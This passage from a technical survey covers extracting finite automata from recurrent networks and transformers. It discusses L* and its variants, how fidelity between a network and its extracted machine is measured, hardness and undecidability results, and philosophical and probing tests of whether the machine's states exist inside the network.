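Another LSTM learned to recognize strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them. L* constructed the correct DFA for this language after 9.5 seconds, but 85 seconds later the comparison found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". When time ran out, the DFA had 118 states and agreed with the network on all the training strings and on over 99.9% of random ones. This final DFA describes the network better, but the earlier one would have been more useful to someone who wanted the language, as Omlin and Giles did.

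L* is sensitive to such irregularities because it treats every verdict as certain, even when the network's confidence is low. *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles* (Wu, 2020) proposes using this confidence as well. The network gives each string x a score Q(x) between −1 and 1, whose sign is the verdict and whose size is the confidence. The aim is to find the smallest DFA for which the sum of |Q(x)|, over all strings where the DFA and the network disagree, stays below a chosen limit. This is hard to do efficiently. Wu's polynomial-time algorithm, which merges states with nearly the same behaviour, can have an error exponentially larger than the limit. Wu turned to general constraint solvers, which can keep the error within the limit but may take very long.

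A network's behavior on unfamiliar strings depends on how it was trained, as Adriaensen and Maene (2024) show in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*. A transformer looks back at all the earlier symbols at once and has no hidden state that it carries from step to step. Adriaensen and Maene therefore apply the region method to the activations just before the output layer. They also let the entries of the L* table be any output, not only "accept" or "reject", which gives a Moore machine. Zhang, Wei and Sun had instead trained a recurrent network that year to imitate a transformer, then extracted a DFA from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the states of such a DFA belong to the recurrent network, not the transformer.

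Extraction recovered the target machine from 19 of 21 small transformers, three trained on each of seven languages. Two of the 19 results, both for parity, are misleading. Those transformers worked only on short strings, and the extraction checked only strings that short. Near the end of strings of length 100, the extracted machines matched the transformers' outputs only about half the time.

In a second experiment, the transformers were trained only on accepted strings. Some of the languages have a garbage state, like D in "no 000", from which no continuation is accepted, so the training data contained no strings that reach it. For three of these languages, small Moore machines matched the transformers almost perfectly, and these were the target machines without the garbage state. For the language of strings of only ones, the machines matched the transformers throughout the test strings,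 even in the last ten positions, where the transformers' outputs were all wrong.

The blanks in the T-maze machine's table also stand for inputs that never occur in training. L* can fill them, because a membership query may use any string. The entry in row c and column j is what the network does at a junction when it has seen no cue. If it turns left there, it can't be following the four-state machine that turns right. But nothing in training shaped these responses, and they may be as irregular as those of the email network. The extracted machine could then have dozens of states, most of them describing responses to inputs that the maze never produces.

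Slimi and colleagues avoid this by learning only from recorded runs. This also helps when there are too many possible inputs to try each one, but it leaves the blanks unfilled.

Filling in the blanks by assumption can be worse than leaving them open, as a recent experiment with brackets shows. A DFA cannot recognise the language of balanced brackets, but a balanced string can be written as a tree, with whatever stands between an opening bracket and its partner as a branch. A tree automaton works from the leaves towards the root and gives each node a state that depends on the states below it. L* can learn such automata by using trees in place of strings, and Barbot and colleagues used this extension in 2021 to extract grammars from recurrent networks. Their method assumes that the network rejects every badly matched string, so it never runs the network on one.

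da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, tested this assumption on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. The older query rule gave a grammar with two rules, which was exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. But when they ran the transformer on the 78 unbalanced strings that had come up along the way, it accepted 33 of them. They then let L* use the transformer's real answers. It tried 12,001 unbalanced strings, of which the transformer accepted 9,535, and the tree automaton grew from 2 states to 53. Since L* chose the strings, these numbers don't give the transformer's overall error rate. They do show that the two-rule grammar was right only about the balanced strings and told nothing of what the transformer did with the rest.

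### Checking one property

A rough automaton can be enough if a researcher only wants to know whether a network ever does some particular thing. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from a DFA that describes all the strings the network is allowed to accept. Each time L* constructs a DFA for the network, they use an exact algorithm to compare it with this specification. If the L* DFA accepts a forbidden string, they run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, they have found a real mistake. Otherwise the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve its DFA. They use random sampling only when the L* DFA satisfies the specification.

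They compared this with random testing alone and with extracting a full DFA before checking it. The test used 30 LSTMs trained on random languages, with 138 specifications in all:

| Method | Mistakes found | Average time | Average length of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Full extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Checking during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

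Random testing found slightly more mistakes, but in strings of over 100 symbols, which give little idea of what went wrong. The automaton can also help find other mistakes related to a known one. In one case the network wrongly accepted abcee, and the first four symbols formed a loop in the DFA. The network also accepted every string that repeats abce up to 100 times and ends in e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such patterns for 81 of the 109 mistakes.

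The final automata were also much smaller, averaging 26 states against 319 for full extraction. Seven further networks had learned to recognise chains of contact between people, and a two-state DFA was enough to find a mistake in each. In the T-maze, a specification might forbid turning left after b. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried the method only on networks that accept or reject, though they expect it to extend to Moore machines.

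### Networks that output probabilities

Many networks output a probability for each string instead of accepting or rejecting it. A weighted automaton can do the same. It has a number, called a weight, on every transition and may follow several paths at once. To compute a string's value, it multiplies the weights along each path, together with a starting and a final weight, and adds up the results.

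For weighted automata, the counterpart of the L* table is the Hankel matrix. Its entry for row p and column s is f(ps), the value of the string p followed by s. L* counts different rows, but the number of states a weighted automaton needs depends on the rank of the matrix, the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. A weighted automaton with d states can compute f if and only if the rank is at most d. For "no 000", with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the four distinct rows are 1110, 1100, 1000 and 0000. The last row is all zeros and adds nothing to the rank, so three states are enough. A weighted automaton needs no garbage state because the values become zero.

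To extract such an automaton, one runs the network to fill in a finite part of the matrix, then uses a singular value decomposition to find the closest matrix of a chosen rank r. The transition weights for a symbol σ come from a second matrix with entries f(pσs). Choosing r is like choosing k in k-means. If r is too small, the automaton loses real distinctions, and if r is too large, the automaton fits noise.

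This method, called spectral learning, needs only the network's values for chosen strings. Ayache and colleagues used it in 2018 to describe recurrent networks with weighted automata, without equivalence queries. In 2020, Okudono and colleagues returned to a procedure like L* and used regression on the hidden states to look for counterexamples.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a one-layer transformer. The transformer's attention mechanism outputs a weighted average over all earlier symbols. The paper shows that a recurrent network can compute this average by keeping running totals of the numerator and denominator. Because the weights depend on the latest symbol, the network must restart both totals at each position. Spectral learning then turns the recurrent network into a weighted automaton.

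This procedure is still far from practical for large language models, because it needs a row and a column for every string up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the strings of length two alone would need 2.5 billion rows.

### From an automaton back to a network

Researchers have also gone in the opposite direction and built networks from automata. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, work with state-space models, recurrent networks whose update is linear:

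x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C x(t).

Here x is the hidden state, u the input and y the output. Such a model can provably reproduce any Moore machine exactly. The vector e_i, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, represents state i, and A leaves it unchanged. The input u encodes the current state together with the new symbol. If this pair leads from state i to state k, the matching column of B is e_k − e_i, so the update gives e_i + e_k − e_i = e_k. C then maps e_k to the output for state k. The input must include the state because a linear update could not otherwise make a symbol's effect depend on the state.

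Ordinary training rarely found an exact solution. On machines from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that design controllers automatically, L* perfectly reproduced 77.3% of the targets, while state-space models with random initial weights reproduced 33.3%. But L* had an advantage because it could query the target machine, while the models learned from a fixed set of recorded runs.

Fishell and colleagues then used Moore machines as starting points for tasks that no finite machine can solve. They tested arbiters, which decide which of several clients may use a shared resource, and added a limit that depends on how often each client has had its turn since the start. Models that started from the Moore machine of the simpler arbiter without this limit, plus a little noise, got only 10% to 50% of outputs right before training. They reached 90% accuracy an average of 243 passes through the training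 data sooner than models with random starting weights. With five clients, they were almost perfect after 300 passes, while the randomly initialised models were still at 60% after 950.

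## How closely does an extracted machine match the network's behaviour?

Fidelity measures how closely an extracted machine matches its network. One can also measure how closely either the network or the machine matches the language the network was supposed to learn, and a good score on one of these three comparisons is easy to mistake for a good score on another. Two studies provide examples. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used k-means on second-order networks, in which each weight applies to the product of a hidden unit and an input. *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud) used L* on LSTMs and GRUs.

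| Language and test strings | Network agrees with language | Machine agrees with language | Machine agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 000; strings of length 200 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Even number of 0s and of 1s; strings up to length 15 | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| At least three 0s, then an even number of 1s; strings up to length 15 | 93% | 99% | 94% |

The machine in the first row recognises the correct language but does not match its network. The network had made no mistakes on short test strings, but at length 200 it accepted nearly everything, although almost every string of that length contains 000 and should be rejected. In the second row, the LSTM accepted the strings of the language and about as many others. The machine extracted from it copied these mistakes, although it has four states, the same number as the correct machine.

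Wang and colleagues did not measure the last figure in the first row, but it follows from the other two. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the machine and the network agree on a string when both are right or both are wrong. If the network is right on a share a of the strings and the machine on a share b, fidelity lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For example, if both are right 90% of the time, fidelity can be anything from 80% to 100%.

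### Fidelity depends on the test strings

Fidelity is a probability, so it needs a distribution D from which to draw the test strings:

fidelity = Pr[machine(x) = network(x)], with x drawn from D.

There are infinitely many strings, so no distribution can give them all equal weight. Wu, who weights strings by the network's confidence, suggests reducing the weight of long strings if the network is likely to be less accurate on them. Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw symbols at random and stop with probability p before each one, which gives an average length of 1/p − 1.

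With p = 0.1, the average length is 9, and fewer than one string in a billion has 200 symbols or more. A machine could differ from its network on all of these strings and still have a fidelity of almost exactly 100%. With p = 0.01, strings that long make up 13% of the sample, so the same machine's fidelity would be at most 87%.

A rare class causes a similar problem. The language in the third row of the table contains at most 49 of the 65,534 binary strings with 1 to 15 symbols, but the LSTM accepted about 7% of the 65,534. A one-state machine that rejects everything would therefore match the LSTM on about 93% of the strings, so the extracted machine's fidelity of 94% is hardly better.

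Wickramasinghe and colleagues also report that the network accepted 94% of the strings that the machine accepted. But the F1 score, which combines this share with the share of the network's accepted strings that the machine also accepted, was only 0.19. The second share was therefore only about a tenth.

Long strings can also make a wrong machine look better. Wang and colleagues trained two networks with nine hidden units, one of them on "no 000", and extracted an incorrect machine from each. These machines were 93% and 98% accurate on short strings. As the strings got longer, the networks made more mistakes but the machines made fewer, because nearly all long strings are outside the language and the machines rejected most of them.

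Inputs that never occur in training are the extreme case, because a test set of ordinary inputs gives them no weight. The blanks in the T-maze machine's table are an example. The machine can be reduced to either of two four-state machines, and both match any network that solves the maze on every run, however many runs one tests.

Suppose a tester replaces the cue with a neutral corridor input in a third of the runs, and the network always turns left in those runs. The machine that turns left without a cue still predicts every turn, but the other predicts only two thirds of them. If the network's choice without a cue depended instead on the length of the corridor, neither machine would be right. Both machines could have 100% fidelity in the original maze whichever way the network behaves without a cue.

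### A statistical equivalence query

Random testing can take the place of the equivalence query in L*, with a known risk of error. Angluin proposed this variant herself, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues note. One chooses a tolerance ε, a failure probability δ and a distribution D, and tests the i-th hypothesis on

m = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

strings drawn independently from D, rounding m up. If the hypothesis and the network disagree on one of them, that string is the counterexample. If they agree on all of them, L* stops and returns the hypothesis.

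For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis needs 369 strings and the tenth needs 993. If a hypothesis disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of the strings, the probability that m random strings all miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The formula above sets m so that this last bound equals δ/2^i for the i-th hypothesis. The bounds for all hypotheses, δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on, add up to at most δ. The formula includes the term i ln 2 because each new hypothesis is another chance for a wrong one to pass by luck.

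If L* stops in this way, the machine is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of strings drawn from D. This guarantee holds regardless of the network's internal structure. Membership queries remain important because, as Wu recounts, Kearns and Valiant showed that learning DFAs to this standard from random examples alone is hard under common cryptographic assumptions.

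The guarantee covers only strings from D, and it allows mistakes on rare ones. For example, a network may have learned "no 000" perfectly, while D consists of random strings of length 200, of which only about one in 17 million is in the language. The one-state machine that rejects everything will almost certainly pass the test with 369 strings without violating the guarantee, because its error is far below 1%. If D consists of strings of length 10 instead, the network accepts 504 of the 1,024 possible strings, and the same machine will fail within the first few tests.

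Passing the test also gives only an upper limit on how often the machine and the network disagree. Estimating the actual rate to within one percentage point takes more strings. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 18,445 are enough for 95% confidence.

L* may never stop if the network's language is not regular. Mayr and Yovine, who adapted the PAC version of L* to neural networks in 2018, therefore limited the number of states and the length of the strings in membership queries, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe. If L* stops at one of these limits, the last hypothesis has not passed its test, so one has to estimate its error separately.

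### The exact problem

Marzouk notes that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether two DFAs accept the same strings. But Bollig's result on networks that accept no strings rules out a general method for comparing a DFA with a recurrent network. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves related results for networks that give each string a probability.

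Their first result concerns networks with one hidden layer and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No algorithm can decide for every such network whether it gives all strings the same probabilities as a given probabilistic automaton. This is true even if the automaton has one state and the alphabet has one symbol, a. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any computer program and its input. A network of this type can simulate the program step by step, storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the program halts.
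2. Set up the output so that, as long as this unit is 0, the network continues with another a or ends the string with equal probability. The string of n a's then has probability 1/2^(n+1).
3. Compare the network with the one-state automaton that always chooses between a and the end with equal probability. The two agree on every string if and only if the program never halts.

No algorithm can decide whether an extracted machine and its network agree, because it would also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

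Restricting the comparison to strings of at most m symbols makes the problem decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is still EXP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. The number m is written in binary, so a short problem statement can specify a very large maximum length.

The undecidability proof needs hidden values with unlimited precision, which no real computer has. A network with finite precision has finitely many hidden states and is itself a finite automaton, so an exact comparison is possible in principle. But 50 hidden units with 32 bits each have 2^1600 possible states, or more than 10^481.

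Some comparisons remain hard even with very low precision. Suppose the network's probabilities for all strings add up to 1, as do the automaton's, and we want to know whether the two probabilities for any string differ by more than c. An algorithm can check strings one by one until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in both the network and the automaton. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c in both, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c.

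Marzouk and de la Higuera show that this question is NP-hard when string length is limited, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely. The result also holds for LSTMs, GRUs and networks that need only two bits for each weight and hidden unit. But the network in their proof is trivial, since it gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The difficulty comes from a probabilistic automaton that follows many paths at once. A DFA follows only one path, so the proof does not cover DFAs.

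### Results across languages and networks

Systematic evaluations mostly use the seven Tomita languages, for which the correct machines are known. Wang and colleagues trained ten second-order networks on each language, with different random initial hidden states. They extracted 13 machines from each network by varying k from 3 to 15, giving 130 machines per language. All 130 were correct for the language of strings of only ones, but only half were correct for the hardest language, in which an even number of zeros must follow every odd run of ones. On average across the seven languages, 75% of the machines were correct.

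Many of the failures happened because k was too small. The machines extracted for three of the languages needed five to seven states, partly because the training data contained no strings shorter than three symbols and the machines used extra states to reflect this. When k was large enough, the initial hidden state made little difference.

In this study, "correct" means that the machine classified every test string as the language does, so the 75% reflects agreement with the language rather than with the network. Early in training, a machine can match the language well but the network poorly. After ten passes through the training data, one network for the hardest language was right on 9% of strings of length 200, while the machine extracted from it was right on all of them. For the language with even numbers of 0s and 1s, extraction produced a correct machine only once the network had learned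 the task. After 750 passes the network was right 44% of the time and the machine 67%, and after 800 passes both were always right.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with five types of network. They ranked the languages by how evenly they divide the strings into accepted and rejected ones. If r is the share of strings of length N that the language accepts, their measure is

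H = 1 + log₂(r(1 − r))/N, as N grows without limit.

H is 0 for the language of strings containing only 1s, about 0.88 for "no 000", and 1 for the language of strings with even numbers of 0s and 1s. In that last language, changing any one symbol of an accepted string makes it unacceptable, so the network has to use every symbol.

All the networks learned their training strings perfectly, but the extraction results varied a lot. On the two languages with H = 1, only second-order networks and a related type that also multiplies hidden values by inputs gave any correct machines. LSTMs and GRUs gave none. On most of the easier languages, success rates rarely exceeded 50%. For the language of strings that repeat "10", the machines from simple recurrent networks were close to 100% accurate, but only about 10% of them were correct. This is the rare-class problem again, because the language contains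 at most one string of each length.

Extraction from the LSTMs and GRUs may have failed because of k-means. Wang and colleagues suggest that these networks' hidden vectors may not form a separate region for each state. L* does not depend on such regions in the same way, and Weiss and colleagues had used it to extract the correct machine from GRUs for all seven languages.

With L*, the result depends on the search for counterexamples. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues treated the network as a black box and used the current hypothesis to generate test strings, a method from software testing called model-guided conformance testing. A test string typically takes the hypothesis to one of its states, continues with some further symbols, and ends with a suffix that distinguishes the states. This covers rarely visited states,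 which purely random strings may miss.

Unlike the PAC test, one classic version, the W-method, guarantees that a finite set of test strings will find any disagreement, provided the network's minimal automaton has at most e more states than the hypothesis. For the four-state "no 000" machine, this takes at most 84 strings if e = 1, but up to 49,140 if e = 10 and about 50 million if e = 20. Nobody knows in advance how large e must be for a trained network.

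The learning algorithm also affects how much the result depends on the search for counterexamples. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compared L* with KV, another algorithm that learns from queries. L* needs fewer rounds than KV and depends less on finding counterexamples. KV needs n rounds for a DFA with n states, which makes it easier to stop early when no finite automaton can match the network.

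Among these evaluations, only the one by Wickramasinghe and colleagues reports all three comparisons for every network. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with 16 hidden units, on each of the Tomita languages and 20 others. They looked for counterexamples much as Weiss and colleagues did, but split a region with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting vectors, which takes less computation than training a support vector machine. The extracted machines matched 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs on all test strings, within a limit of ten seconds per network.

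The worst match was for strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The correct machine needs 32 states, because it has to remember the last five symbols. The LSTM was right 99% of the time, but the extracted machine had 28 states and agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of the strings. L* was still improving the extracted machine when time ran out, so a longer run might have given a better match.

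The test covered every string up to the maximum training length, which was 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets and 10 for three-letter ones. The search for counterexamples stopped at the same length. The perfect scores therefore don't cover longer strings, such as the 200-symbol strings on which Wang and colleagues' "no 000" network failed.

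## Are the machine's states really inside the network?

Even if a network's outputs perfectly match those of the automaton extracted from it, this doesn't show how the network arranges its hidden states. In 1993, Kolen gave two reasons to doubt that these hidden states form the states of a finite machine.

### Nearby vectors that come apart

Kolen's first example is a network with three hidden units and no input. At each step it computes a new hidden vector from the old one using fixed weights and the tanh function, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. The output is A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen followed 1,000 hidden vectors that started within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step they had moved together to another corner of the space, and the ball had stretched in one direction. At the seventh step they lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first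 time. After 17 steps they were spreading along a two-dimensional sheet, and by about 50 steps they covered the whole attractor, which is the set of vectors where the network's runs end up.

An extraction method that puts the ball in one region treats all 1,000 vectors as the same state. But these vectors produce many different output sequences, and a deterministic machine without input can produce only one from a given state. With smaller regions, the sequences take longer to diverge, but they still do.

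Another of Kolen's examples makes this easy to check. At each step, a number between 0 and 1 is doubled and the whole part is dropped. If the interval is divided into thirds called A, B and C, points in A go to A or B, points in B go to C or A, and points in C go to B or C. With any larger number of equal cells, doubling still stretches each cell over exactly two cells, so every state has two possible successors. Two points a millionth apart are about half the interval apart after 19 steps. CrySSMEx splits a state whenever one input leads from it to several others, so it would keep splitting until it ran out of recorded vectors.

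The toy network that accepts strings ending in 1 does the opposite, halving the distance between two hidden values at every step if they receive the same symbols. Whether Kolen's objection applies therefore depends on the network's dynamics. He gives the weights of his three-unit network but reports no training, so his example shows what a recurrent network can do but doesn't show what training usually produces.

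### Regions that the observer chooses

The second objection concerns a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the point is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. If the point moves 45° between looks, the observer may write rrrrllll repeatedly. If it moves 48°, the record can alternate between rrrrllll and rrrrlll.

Kolen calls each run of r's with the following run of l's a sentence. At any one speed, the number of r's and the number of l's in a sentence differ by at most one. He then collects the sentences of many dots with different speeds. This gives the language

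r^n l^n, r^n l^(n+1), r^(n+1) l^n, for every n > 0,

where r^n means n r's in a row. No finite automaton can recognise it, because the automaton would have to remember an unlimited count of r's. A context-free grammar can describe it, as it can balanced brackets, by pairing each r with an l.

If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, the sentences become runs of r's, c's and l's whose lengths again differ by at most one. A context-free grammar can match two unlimited counts but not three, so this language needs a more powerful, context-sensitive grammar, even though the wheel has not changed. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines whether a dynamical system counts as a finite automaton.

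That conclusion is too strong for most extraction. The unlimited counts come from pooling dots of every speed. A single dot at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences when there are two regions, and at most seven when there are three. A trained network also has a readout, which fixes what counts as "accept" or "turn left" before anyone observes the network. The observer still chooses how to divide the hidden states, and a bad choice can make a simple network look complicated. Kolen thought this was harmless if one wants only the machine and will throw the network away.

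### When the states have to be there

*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996) proves that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the minimal machine. The theorem requires the computation to be robust, meaning that the network keeps giving the right outputs even if noise moves its hidden vector by up to some fixed distance at every step.

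*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on recurrent networks and automata, spells out the result. Each state q of the machine has its own region X_q in the space of hidden vectors. The regions don't overlap, and each has an interior, meaning that it contains at least a small ball. The text goes on to define when a network behaves as a given machine:

- The initial hidden vector lies in the region of the start state.
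- If the machine goes from q to q′ on a symbol, that symbol takes every vector in X_q into X_q′.
- Every vector in X_q gives the output of q.

A network that tolerates noise must keep the machine's states in separate regions. Suppose the network tolerates noise of size ε, and take a hidden vector that it reaches when the minimal machine is in state q. Every vector in the ball of radius ε around this one must lead to the same later outputs as q, since noise could have put the network there. The balls of two different states can't overlap, because some suffix distinguishes the states and a shared vector would have to give two different outputs on it. If the hidden values are bounded, there is room for only finitely many separate balls. For example, a single unit with values between 0 and 1 that tolerates errors of 0.05 has room for about ten states.

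Noisy networks of this kind can therefore recognise only regular languages. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof*, fixed a mistake in his original argument for this corollary. Maass and Orponen (1996), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, also showed that arbitrarily small noise reduces analog computation to the power of finite automata. Such noise would destroy the memory that Marzouk and de la Higuera's program-simulating network stores in the digits of its hidden values.

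Casey's theorem and Kolen's first example don't conflict. In Kolen's network, a displacement of 0.01 can change the output from the seventh step on, so the network is not robust to noise of that size. A robust network may still behave chaotically inside its regions. For example, a network could have one unit that switches between two well-separated values to track parity, and a second unit that repeatedly doubles its value, as in the example above, but is ignored by the readout. Dividing the values of both units into a grid gives states with several successors for the same input, while dividing only the first unit's values in two gives the two-state parity machine. Casey's regions exist in this network, but a method that groups vectors by distance may not find them.

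The condition is also hard to meet, because it must hold for strings of every length. In Zeng and colleagues' networks, the groups of hidden vectors merged on longer strings, so the theorem doesn't apply to those networks on strings longer than they could handle.

van Rossem and Saxe found that ordinary training can create the necessary organisation. Their parity networks saw strings of at most ten symbols, and one of them remained accurate up to 10,000. Early in training, each string had its own hidden vector, so the extracted automaton was a tree with a branch for every string. When the training error reached zero, vectors began to merge. In their explanation, nearby vectors give similar outputs, so gradient descent can correct one output by moving its vector towards a neighbour that is already right. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on all future outputs.

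Merging required enough training strings and small initial weights. Otherwise the network fitted its training strings with a tree and was right only half the time on strings of 100 symbols. Even in successful networks, many equivalent vectors never merged, especially those that short strings produce, so the extracted automaton had more states than parity needs.

Kolen himself advised studying recurrent networks as dynamical systems. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) do this in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*. They extract stable attractors from a network's trajectories, along with the connections by which the network can move from one attractor to another. On a controlled benchmark task, these attractors helped explain the network's behaviour. Ceni and colleagues expect the method to work at least for tasks with a finite number of stable states.

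### Does a rock implement every automaton?

The question of when a physical system contains an automaton's states is older than the dispute about networks. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

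We can map an automaton without inputs that alternates between states A and B onto the physical states of a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside constantly affects the rock, so its complete physical state never repeats. If s1 to s7 are its states during the seven minutes, we can define a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through the sequence abababa, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA. We can construct a similar mapping for any other automaton without inputs.

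Chalmers objects that this only relabels one run. To implement an automaton, a system must also make the right transitions in situations that did not occur, and Putnam's mapping does not guarantee that it would. For example, a rock in state a would still have to move to b if conditions were slightly different. If the automaton has further states C and D that the run never reached, some physical states must correspond to them and lead to the right successors.

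But Chalmers finds that counterfactual transitions are not enough either. Suppose a system gives the right outputs and also keeps a record of every input so far. If we label each possible record with the state the automaton would be in after those inputs, all the transitions will be correct. A dial with enough settings can represent the states that the automaton can't reach from its starting state. With such a record and dial, a device that always outputs zero would implement a machine that tests whether numbers are prime and outputs zero whatever it finds. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive, so he turns to automata whose states have several components and requires each component to correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

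The same problem arises in the toy network, whose hidden value h records past inputs in its binary digits. One could assign each h to one of four states, according to the last symbol and whether the number of ones so far is odd. Every transition would be correct for any further input, even though the parity never affects the output.

Casey's requirement that regions have an interior rules out this mapping. Every value of h has values with an even number of ones and values with an odd number arbitrarily close to it, so the smallest disturbance can change the parity. The regions for the last symbol, h < 1/2 and h ≥ 1/2, do have interiors. An extracted machine's transitions should therefore hold under small changes to the hidden vector as well as under different inputs.

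*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Extraction requires more than a trace, because the extracted machine has to predict runs that nobody has recorded.

To meet Chalmers's requirement, a researcher must first fix the mapping from hidden vectors to states, then show that many different vectors from each region go to the right next region on every symbol, including symbols that never followed at that point in the recorded runs. Weiss and colleagues' comparison method ties the automaton's states to regions of the network's state space, which Adriaensen and Maene consider a strength. But it checks less than Chalmers requires, because it determines each region's transitions from a single vector.

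### Reading the state from the hidden vector

A direct test is to run the network and the machine side by side, label each hidden vector with the machine's current state, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) did this for 59 regular languages with known minimal machines (the random machines had up to 12 states). They trained 1,416 networks and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate.

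Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, separated the sampled vectors perfectly by machine state in 91% of the networks. Linear discriminant analysis, another linear method, did so in 74%. In GRUs, both methods succeeded in 88% of cases.

These classifiers used the correct machine's states as labels. Muškardin and colleagues also tested whether clustering could find the states without labels. They measured the ambiguity of each cluster k as

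−Σ_q p(q | k) log p(q | k),

where p(q | k) is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states in the machine. The ambiguity is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all of them. For the four-state "no 000" machine, a cluster that is half Z0 and half Z1 has an ambiguity of 0.5.

With eight times as many clusters as machine states, k-means gave a perfect grouping in 58% of the networks. The average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size, was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Low ambiguity usually required at least four clusters per state, which fits van Rossem and Saxe's finding that networks keep redundant states. Another clustering method gave a perfect grouping in nearly every network, but it produced up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors, so many clusters held only one or two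 vectors.

In the three networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. This is good evidence that networks usually come to separate the states of a regular language when they learn it. It is weaker evidence that a machine can be extracted from a network when nobody knows the correct one, because k-means failed to give a perfect grouping in 42% of cases even with many clusters.

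A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. In the T-maze, a probe could read the walker's position, which has no effect on the choice of arm.

### Swapping hidden states between runs

One can find out what the network uses by changing part of it and watching the output. An interchange intervention sets part of a network to the value it would have had on a different input. In a recurrent network, one can run a string u and save the hidden vector, then run another string v, replace the current hidden vector with the saved one, and continue with a suffix s.

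If a network's whole hidden state is replaced with the one it reaches after reading a string u, and the network then reads a string s, its output is always the one it ordinarily gives on u followed by s, because the hidden state is its only memory. This test therefore only repeats the comparison of outputs. To learn more, one has to replace only the part of the hidden state that supposedly carries the machine's state.

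Suppose a change of coordinates splits each hidden vector h into two parts, z and w, where z is meant to carry the machine's state and w everything else. The test combines z from the network's run on string u with w from its run on string v, converts the pair back into a hidden vector, and runs the network on string s from there. If z carries the state, the network's output should match the machine's output on s when the machine starts from the state it reached after u.

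In the T-maze, u could be the cue a followed by three corridor steps, and v the cue b followed by forty steps. After the swap, the network should turn left at the junction. It should still treat the junction as close, because information about position belongs to w. If the network estimates future reward, as Lambrechts and colleagues' networks do, the estimate should hardly change.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. The score needs a baseline. If both runs in the T-maze have random cues, the cues match half the time, and the swap should then change nothing. A network whose output never changed after a swap would therefore score 50% overall but zero on swaps between different cues, so those swaps should be scored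 separately.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the underlying condition. Changing the network and then translating its state into the high-level model should give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the model. In practice, researchers measure how well the two results agree over some distribution of interventions, so the score depends on which swaps they choose, just as fidelity depends on the test strings.

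*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports a related test. A policy's hidden state typically took about 250 steps to converge in a new episode, but only about 50 when the researchers started the policy with a hidden state that had already converged. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions along which two sets of measurements vary together, to select the most important directions in the hidden state. Convergence still took about 50 steps when they kept these directions and randomised the rest, but about 250 when they did the reverse.

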